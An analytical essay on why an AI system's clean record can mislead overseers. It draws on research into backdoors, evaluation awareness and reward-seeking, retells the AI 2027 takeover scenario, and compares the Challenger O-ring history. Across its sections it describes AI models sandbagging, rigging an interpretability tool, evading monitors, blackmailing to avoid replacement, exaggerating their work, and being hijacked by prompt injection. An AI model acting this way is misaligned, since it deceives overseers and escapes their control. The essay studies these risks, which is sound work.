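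To do better, A needs a test that an aligned AI and one with a hidden flaw would pass at different rates. Suppose the company disguises a test as ordinary unsupervised work so well that an aligned AI passes 95 per cent of the time and a flawed AI of either kind passes 30 per cent. If the AI passes, the probability of a hidden flaw falls from 7 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. If it fails, that probability rises to 39 per cent, and confidence in alignment drops to 34 per cent. Surprise audits, examination of a model's internal workings and experiments on what a model believes could all supply this kind of evidence. It is hard to know, however, that a flawed AI would pass only 30 per cent of the time. Researchers can estimate such figures by building flaws into models and counting how often a test finds them, although a flaw that arises naturally may be harder to find.

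The calculation is too favourable to A because it assumes the AI doesn't change. In Karnofsky's story, the developers have caught the AI misbehaving and trained it to stop, so the chance of a hidden flaw depends on what that training does. If the training teaches the AI to hide the fault once for every seven times it removes the fault, the chance of a hidden flaw after a long clean record is about one in eight.

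### Whether training teaches concealment

Cotra argues that training could favour concealment. Developers can penalise only the bad behaviour they detect, so a model can avoid penalties by being honest or by hiding its deception carefully. If developers ever miss a deception, or mistakenly reward one, a careful deceiver will score higher than an honest model. Even if they never do, the honest model will only match the deceiver's score. Cotra therefore expects that penalising warning signs would make a misaligned model more patient. Her argument doesn't establish how often training would produce concealment. She also assumes that developers take only basic safety measures, and she isn't confident of her conclusion even then.

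Hubinger and colleagues tested part of the claim in 2024. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts, they built models that behaved deceptively only when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the flaw. In adversarial training, one of the methods they used, developers search for situations that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. This taught the models to conceal the flaw better. Training against a fault can therefore produce the result that B fears. But the researchers had put the flaw there on purpose, so their experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training creates one.

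A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, is closer to ordinary practice. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen and colleagues trained models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, fell sharply. But the models also showed more *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell when they are being tested, which can make their behaviour in tests unrepresentative.

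*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports counterfactual tests in which reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. The result doesn't establish that most of it did, and other studies offer mixed evidence on whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour.

Evaluation awareness is also hard to measure. Researchers often look for it in a model's written reasoning, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which models learned from synthetic documents how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning that they might be in a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models in use can already tell evaluation from deployment and alter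 their behaviour accordingly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to distinguish models that behave well for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model. A clean record is hard to interpret for the same reason.

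The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs to see whether its behaviour changed too. They used a language model to write thousands of memos, news articles and other documents about a fictional situation in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that swapped what the grader rewards with what the leadership wants. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so that the model would have no example to imitate.

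It was important to set the grader against the leadership. If a model learns only that the grader likes something, it may reasonably guess that users or developers like it too, and do it for their sake. In the honesty experiment, the measure of reward-seeking is the difference between two rates of dishonesty:

gap = R(grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty) − R(grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion)

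R is the share of attempts in which the model breaks a promise. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The test was a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could not finish the task without it. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts:

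| Version of o3 | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The column for a grader that rewards honesty resembles A's chart on a small scale. Broken promises fell from 24 to 9 per cent, and someone who saw only those figures would conclude that more training had made the model more honest. But in the other condition, broken promises more than doubled. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

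The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also covers harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew on average during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The method also worked fairly well on models the researchers had trained to have particular loyalties, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Another model, which the safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

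The honesty result comes from two versions of one model on short tasks, and the lack of safety training means the result doesn't describe the o3 that the public used. Training a model on false documents may change more than the intended belief. The researchers also had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results, so finding no gap in another model could mean either that it was free of reward-seeking or that the method had failed.

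The experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes somebody is rewarding, and that this dependence can grow during training. It does not show that the model had a long-term plan, and it does not directly test whether penalising bad behaviour teaches concealment, because the o3 run was training for capability. Højmark and colleagues infer that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. They also report that the 2025 anti-scheming training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

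### The reply that the training may simply work

Karnofsky describes his argument as nowhere near watertight. He accepts that training by trial and error might work as intended, especially if developers avoid mistakes in their feedback. It might produce AIs that do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows. In that case, A's interpretation of the chart would be correct.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, offers some evidence for this in his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025 he was worried enough about deception and cheating in heavily trained models to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to draw another into misbehaving, while a third judges the result. On this measure its models improved considerably between May and November 2025. Simple remedies worked, such as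 adding some targeted training material after earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's measure of that kind of misconduct then fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

Leike also partly answers the worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it recognised the tests, it should have behaved worse afterwards. Instead it became less aware and less misaligned. He concludes that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with overall progress. This is better evidence than a falling incident count, because Anthropic changed one of the things that might have made the count misleading. It still relies on a measure that Leike himself calls very imperfect, and he can speak only for Anthropic's models.

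Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a much less favourable account of Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Its author, a researcher, found that the models often exaggerated what they had done and skipped the harder parts of long and difficult tasks. They quite commonly cheated on very difficult ones without making this clear. The researcher thinks AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, which is roughly what B would expect from training that rewards appearances. But when the researcher asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The researcher attributes the behaviour to bad habits from training rather than deliberate sabotage, and describes unusually demanding use, which may make such faults more common.

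The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different work. Leike thinks alignment is still in "easy mode", since people can read and understand what the models produce, and he expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once people can't. The Redwood researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that the specific faults would be much reduced within a year, but thought similar ones very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is difficult. On such tasks, people both train the AI and judge its record by how good its work looks to them. A company that extends an AI's powers from work the company can check to work it can't should therefore give the earlier record much less weight than A does.

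## AI 2027 and the system that earns its own promotion

Karnofsky's two speakers argue over a chart of an AI's behaviour, and both assume the chart is accurate. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, people eventually decide how far to trust an AI by looking at evidence that the AI has prepared for them. The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, developed the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, which they found more plausible, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. This section looks at how the AI gets into a position to do that.

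### How Agent-4 comes to run the company

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of numbered AI models. By spring 2027, Agent-3 can do all of the company's programming. The safety team can't tell whether it has absorbed the "Spec", the document that sets out how it should behave. Its behaviour is consistent with having absorbed the Spec, but also with biding its time. It fabricates data less often during honesty training, but this is ambiguous in the same way as in Karnofsky's story. Management argues that its techniques seem to work in practice, so the doubters have to prove their case. Agent-3, which tends to tell people what they want to hear, agrees that current methods seem to be working.

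Over the summer, the company starts to take Agent-3's advice on allocating resources and handling the government. Staff are wary at first, but they defer to it more as it builds "a strong track record on short-term decisions", whose results people can see. But the company's most important question is how to build the next model safely, and a bad answer might look fine for years.

Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Employees can barely follow the work, and they relate to the AIs much as a board of directors relates to its company. Agent-4 controls much of the daily operation. It also handles cybersecurity, because it is the best hacker available and China has already stolen an earlier model. OpenBrain can give it this job without being sure it is aligned, as long as it thinks any alternative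 would be worse.

Nobody decides to reduce scrutiny, but the checks become less effective as the AI becomes more capable. Copies of Agent-3, which are much less intelligent than Agent-4, still check every line of its code. The AI Futures Project also calculates that if the company used 1 per cent of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needed a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4 to process the same amount, it could cover only a tenth of Agent-4's internal processing.

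By this stage Agent-4 has its own aims, which are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It doesn't try to escape, and Lifland explains why in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. An escaped AI would have few chips to run on, and people would unite against it if they noticed. If it stays and seems trustworthy, it can end up advising the company's leaders and then the government's. Agent-4 therefore has a reason to behave well for as long as good behaviour brings it more responsibility.

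### The vote to continue

Researchers still find evidence against Agent-4. It does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity indicate that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

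The winning argument is that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the committee's members would also lose a lot of power by slowing down. OpenBrain then amends the Spec and briefly retrains the model, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

The committee's vote is an odd fit for a trust ratchet, because the committee has seen the danger signs and four of its ten members want to stop. Competition influences the result at least as much as trust does. If DeepCent were three years behind, OpenBrain could spend six months testing Agent-4 and still be comfortably ahead. Only two members would then have to change their minds to reverse the vote. Trust matters more before the vote, when it helps put Agent-4 at the centre of the company, and afterwards, when the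 warning signs have gone and members who voted out of fear of China can tell themselves that the system was safe all along.

### Agent-5's case for itself

Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, and it secretly designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November, after some debate. Agent-5 has a substantially different design and no record of its own, so the company is relying on a reputation that earlier models earned.

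Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and email and knows what evidence would alarm the committee. It makes sure none appears, and it supplies evidence that would encourage the committee to give it more autonomy. For example, it builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. It also shows what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants more efficiently, inventing profitable products and helping the armed forces. The committee is delighted and agrees to give it more autonomy.

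According to the AI Futures Project, this isn't difficult, because the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. In the scenario's timeline, the committee voted at most two months earlier. That is a very short clean record for a new system, and any harm it did could easily take longer to show.

By the end of the year, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are using Agent-5, most of them for hours a day. Those who use it outcompete rivals who refuse. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but the public discounts them, as others discounted Bostrom's doubter, because earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, disinformation and stock-market crashes did not come true. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations".

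People have to believe that the AI is aligned at fewer of these steps than one might expect:

| Step | Why people go along with it | Must they believe the AI is aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 advises on strategy | Its short-term advice has been good | Partly, since they could discount advice they suspected |
| Agent-4 runs daily work and cybersecurity | It outperforms the alternatives, and spies are a threat | No |
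| The committee keeps Agent-4 | A rival is two months behind and the evidence is inconclusive | No, though they must think it might be |
| Agent-5 gains autonomy | Its evidence is convincing and nothing has gone wrong | Yes |
| Officials adopt Agent-5 | It is useful, rivals have it, and past alarms proved false | Partly |
| Its recommendations almost always pass | Its advice is excellent and officials depend on it | Hardly, once working without it seems impossible |

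### Why the AI's own evidence is worth so little

Agent-5's false tool resembles Volkswagen's defeat device, except that the cheating is in the measuring equipment. OpenBrain could test the tool on a thousand models with known flaws and it would find every flaw, but those results wouldn't show whether its reading of Agent-5, the only one the company cares about, is accurate.

A short calculation, which is not in the scenario, shows how far such evidence can go. By Bayes' rule, a clean report changes the odds that an AI is aligned as follows:

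odds after = odds before × P(clean report | aligned) ÷ P(clean report | misaligned)

Let q be the probability that the AI, if it is misaligned, has rigged the test. A rigged test always gives a clean report, so P(clean report | misaligned) is at least q, while P(clean report | aligned) is at most 1. A clean report can therefore multiply the odds that the AI is aligned by at most 1/q, however good the test would otherwise be.

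Suppose the committee is 75 per cent confident in Agent-5. If 95 per cent of aligned AIs and 10 per cent of misaligned ones would pass an independent test, a pass could raise the committee's confidence to about 97 per cent. But if there is an even chance that a misaligned Agent-5 would have rigged the test, a clean report can't raise that confidence above 86 per cent. If the chance of rigging is 90 per cent, the limit is 77 per cent, barely above where the committee started. A hundred more clean reports from the same tool wouldn't raise either limit, because one act of rigging could produce them all. A more capable AI would probably be better at rigging tests, so the evidence would get weaker just as the AI asked for more power.

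People can also draw the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case correctly shows that it would always refuse harmful requests from criminals and other bad actors. But an AI that refuses these requests can still have aims of its own, so the safety case is not a good reason to trust Agent-5 with the government.

OpenBrain could avoid the problem by getting evidence that Agent-5 doesn't control. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and researchers expose Agent-4 by questioning isolated copies, which contradict one another. In the Agent-5 ending, however, OpenBrain has few independent checkers left by November. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and the human researchers can read the code but not understand it.

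AI-produced evidence can be poor even when nobody has rigged it. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes the use of AI agents to analyse an incident involving OpenAI's models. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete data. Nothing suggests that the agents were protecting anyone, but a company that relied on such agents to investigate its own models could still get a reassuring report that was wrong.

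### Would the story work more slowly?

*AI 2027* takes nine months to go from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. When they published it, Kokotajlo and his colleagues already thought progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. In the interview, Lifland's median estimate was two years, counting from a slightly easier starting point, and his 80th percentile was around ten years.

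The vote depends heavily on how fast AI research is moving. When it makes a year of progress every week, a rival two months behind is far behind, but a two-month pause would erase the lead. If the same progress took ten years, two months would matter much less. Outside researchers would also have time to examine the warning signs, and elections might replace some of the people in charge.

The government's adoption of Agent-5 would be more believable at a slower pace. In the scenario's version of 2026, the Department of Defense is slow to integrate AI because of its bureaucracy and procurement process. A year later, much of Washington comes to depend on a new system within a few months. Waymo took seven years to go from a permit for driverless highway tests to carrying passengers on California's freeways. Lifland accepts that the government would probably adopt AI later than companies, but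 he expects senior officials to feel pressure once they see colleagues getting more done with it. Officials could quickly adopt AI for advice, which they can get from a laptop, but military systems would probably take longer.

A slower version of the story would therefore involve less of a race and more of a trust ratchet. The AI would have a clean record going back years, and more people would have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

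The group's changes to its forecast dates matter less. At publication, 2027 was the year its forecasters thought most likely, not their median. According to AXRP, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work had moved from 2028 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for the full automation of programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update shortened the group's timelines slightly more. A committee could face the same choice in 2030 or 2035, and its decision would depend more on the length of its lead and the speed of progress at that point than on the date.

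### How much office politics does Agent-5 need?

Agent-5 is better at corporate politics than any group of humans, but the AI Futures Project says the story would work "as-written" if it were only as good at politics and persuasion as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many powerful people already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe, and they have plenty of other things to worry about.

This is convincing for the decisions inside OpenBrain. Human executives and researchers make the case for keeping Agent-4, and the AI has no part in the debate. By November, the committee has already taken the risk once and wants to beat China, so a competent lobbyist could probably persuade it to go further.

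But Agent-5 does things that no lobbyist could do. It builds a measuring instrument that fools specialists, undermines a monitoring system that it largely designed, and reads the company's internal messages, so it knows in advance what would worry each person. The plot needs technical deception far beyond ordinary human ability and unusually good access, but it doesn't need superhuman charm.

The claim is weaker still once the story reaches national politics. In October, Congress is issuing subpoenas and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In November, most of the public supports negotiations with China, which is offering major concessions. A typical lobbyist would also face other lobbyists, including those of OpenBrain's competitors, and would struggle to overcome all of this by Christmas. Agent-5 succeeds largely because it gives officials better advice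 than anyone else, and later because the economy booms. A less impressive system might persuade the committee and then stall in Congress.

### Rivals and successors

*AI 2027* also assumes that Agent-4 is willing and able to build a successor that is loyal to it. *AI 2027 Response*, a published critique, argues that Agent-4 might hold back work on its own replacement unless it had strong guarantees about Agent-5's aims. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, raised the related objection that if people find alignment so hard, an AI may too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably correlated. But he pointed out that Agent-4 holds back some research to gain time, and guessed that it puts at least a thousand times as much effort into the problem as the human researchers could. It might also be easier for an AI to pass on the aims it already has than for people to replace them. Lifland's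 reply gives reasons Agent-4 could succeed but doesn't show that it is likely to. If Agent-4 delayed long enough, OpenBrain might notice that progress had stalled and ask why.

Another objection in the critique is that *AI 2027* overlooks the other big American AI companies, whose political influence could complicate the government's plans. Lifland largely concedes that the assumption of a single leader was weak. When the group began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but reflecting that would have meant rewriting the whole scenario. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the group could have foreseen it.

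A close race could raise or lower trust. Each company would have more reason to ignore warning signs, because a domestic rival could overtake it within weeks. But companies couldn't keep their best systems private for as long, so outsiders would know more about what those systems could do. There would also be more than one powerful AI, and one could check another. Lifland is unsure how much protection this would give, since the government might pick a favourite.

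The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, describes a version in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. An AI from one of them, NeuroMorph, removes a safety check from software for dispensing medicines, and four hospital patients die. The AI had known about the risk and told nobody. NeuroMorph withdraws the AI at once and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 per cent. It retrains the model but can't rule out that the fault has only become harder to see. It uses the new version internally anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

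When Agent-4 comes under suspicion, the President orders it and Elara-3, a third company's AI, to test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs. The government still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down, whereas in *AI 2027* inconclusive evidence was a reason to keep using it.

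Having a substitute available probably helps explain the difference. The government can shut down Agent-4 and still have Elara-3, much as Waymo could leave the freeways and keep its city service. Elara-3 also provides evidence outside Agent-4's control, although a competitor's AI is hardly a neutral judge. But in Veld's version alignment is slightly easier and the American government is somewhat more competent, so the better decision can't be credited to competition alone. The shutdown doesn't settle the matter either, because Agent-4 has already arranged for China to steal a copy of it.

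*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next major scenario, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. It tries to remove the pressure to race by having the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, presents the extra decade as time to solve alignment while keeping everything reversible. A committee in that world would not have to decide what to do about an Agent-4 while a rival was two months behind. But it might still find it hard to withdraw AI from ordinary life, since only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

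## The Space Shuttle Challenger and safety margins worn down by success

The committee in *AI 2027* relaxes after about two uneventful months. Before NASA launched *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, it had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times in nearly five years and brought every crew home. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The seals in a joint of its right booster rocket had failed, and engineers had been finding damage to such seals since the Shuttle's second flight.

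### How the damage became acceptable

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

The warnings began before the Shuttle ever flew. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test the metal parts bent away from each other. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a memo he drafted a few months later mentioned catastrophic failure. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the basic design. Later events followed a pattern:

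| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Accepted erosion on future flights, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
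| January 1985 | Soot had passed two primary rings in the joints between segments, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

A laboratory test supported the 1984 decision. A ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away, slightly more than the worst erosion Thiokol thought possible. A year later, the nozzle ring lost nearly twice Thiokol's estimated maximum. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, blamed a leak test that had failed to detect a bad seal, and raised the test pressure.

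The leak test was also damaging the joints. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that shielded them, which let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. Engineers had found damage in only one joint between segments on the first nine flights, but after the test pressure in those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the missions had such damage. NASA and Thiokol knew about this and accepted it, because a lower-pressure test might miss a ring that did not seal.

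Much of this did not reach senior officials. After the January 1985 flight, an 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention cold weather. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". The problem was marked closed in the system five days before *Challenger* flew, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

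### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing bad has followed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she chose NASA expecting to study misconduct, but found in the original documents that people had followed an established procedure. They could not observe the rings during a flight, so they inspected them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. As the Shuttle kept coming back, they came to see the remaining risk as acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan therefore treats the disaster as a mistake rather than wrongdoing.

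Each decision looked reasonable because people compared it with the one before. In 1981 the standard was no erosion, and hardly anyone would have agreed to fly with a primary O-ring that might not seal at all. People came to accept that risk gradually. Reviewers concentrated on damage "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so once a shuttle had survived some damage, similar damage seemed unremarkable on the next flight.

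*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, describes the same drift in the rules for turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule let NASA use a part for half as long as two samples had run without failing. Then some blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Officials also argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

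Vaughan and the Commission disagree about how to judge the people involved. The Commission thought that NASA and Thiokol accepted rising risks because they had got away with it before. Vaughan thought its members had misunderstood the technical language in which NASA made decisions. She seems right that the problem went deeper than a few reckless managers, but her account fits some of the engineers poorly. In an extract reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers together carried on "as if nothing was wrong". But Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company's vice president in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill a crew, and that October a colleague began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!"

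Safety standards did not slip in every part of the Shuttle programme. Feynman admired the checking of its flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and found only about six. After years of success, managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another.

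### What 24 safe flights could show

Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300.

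The flight record could not have justified the managers' figure. Suppose each flight independently has a probability p of ending in disaster. The chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest loss rate reasonably compatible with the record, we can set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

The solution is p = 11.7 per cent. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, the rule of three that gave a limit of 1 per cent for the office assistant's 300 emails. Here 3/24 gives 12.5 per cent. The 11.7 per cent is an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, not a best estimate, and few people at NASA would have thought the danger was that high. But 24 safe flights could not rule out losing a Shuttle on one flight in every eight or nine. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support a figure of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone.

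The first 24 flights, which all returned safely, were also weak evidence for choosing between the two groups' estimates. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was correct, the chance of such a record was still 79 per cent. If the managers' estimate was correct, it was almost 100 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the successes should have shifted the odds towards the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.27. The loss of *Challenger* should then have shifted them back by a factor of 1,000.

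NASA did have other evidence. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate for a single booster below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

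Counting only safe returns leaves out the evidence from the eroded O-rings. NASA argued that it had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded the rings to only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Engineers add a safety factor to allow for unexpected conditions, and a crack under the expected load means that the design has already failed.

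### The cold launch

The rule of three also assumes that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones. The joints were at about 31°F for the *Challenger* launch, compared with 53°F for the coldest previous launch, in January 1985.

Cold rubber is slower to spring back and follow the metal as a joint opens. In Thiokol's bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about this advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

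In the discussions that night, managers compared the temperatures of flights on which the rings had suffered damage. Some of those flights had been warm and some cold, so there was no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage, which the Commission later put back:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

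If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been only about 1 in 300. The rule of three also gives a much weaker result if we count only similar flights. With four safe returns at 63°F or below, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the loss rate at 53 per cent. No shuttle had flown near 31°F, so the flight record alone could not limit the estimated loss rate at that temperature.

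### What NASA changed

NASA grounded the Shuttle for more than two and a half years, until September 1988. It redesigned the joints, adding a third O-ring and heaters to keep the rubber warm, and set up a new office to oversee safety. A trust ratchet can therefore reverse after a disaster, although in this case seven people had died first.

In 2003 NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, and another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the Shuttle broke up during re-entry. Foam had hit Shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, much as the O-rings had eroded without causing one before *Challenger*. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the accident, and its findings were similar to those on *Challenger*. NASA had repaired the joint but still treated successful flights as evidence that the Shuttle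 was safe.

### From O-rings to AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or other text it reads. In passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that developers increasingly let unreliable AI output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human oversight. They then "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had wondered whether anybody would care about the problem before an attack did serious economic harm.

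In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He described a worm that would take over programmers' computers by prompt injection and copy itself into the software packages they publish. He said that he, like others, gives agents almost complete control of his computer, and that each time nothing goes wrong, he feels that it was fine. He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and none had happened.

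By May his own habits had changed further, and he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for software that other people would use, because the agents had become more reliable (Willison, 2026, *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*). He compares this to using another team's software without reading its code, but notes that a team, unlike an agent, has a reputation to lose. He recognised an element of normalization of deviance in his behaviour and felt guilty about it. This is only one experienced programmer's account, so it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, but it is unusually direct evidence that a good record can reduce scrutiny even when the person knows the danger.

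The statistics of AI agents differ from the Shuttle's because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, which cold weather did not do. Suppose a company's agent has completed a million tasks without a successful attack. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of successful attacks at about 3 in a million tasks. But if only 20 of those tasks contained a serious attempt at prompt injection, the agent has passed only 20 relevant tests, and a determined attacker could still succeed up to about 14 per cent of the time. The company may not know how many attempts there were, and attackers will have more reason to try as agents gain access to more valuable things.

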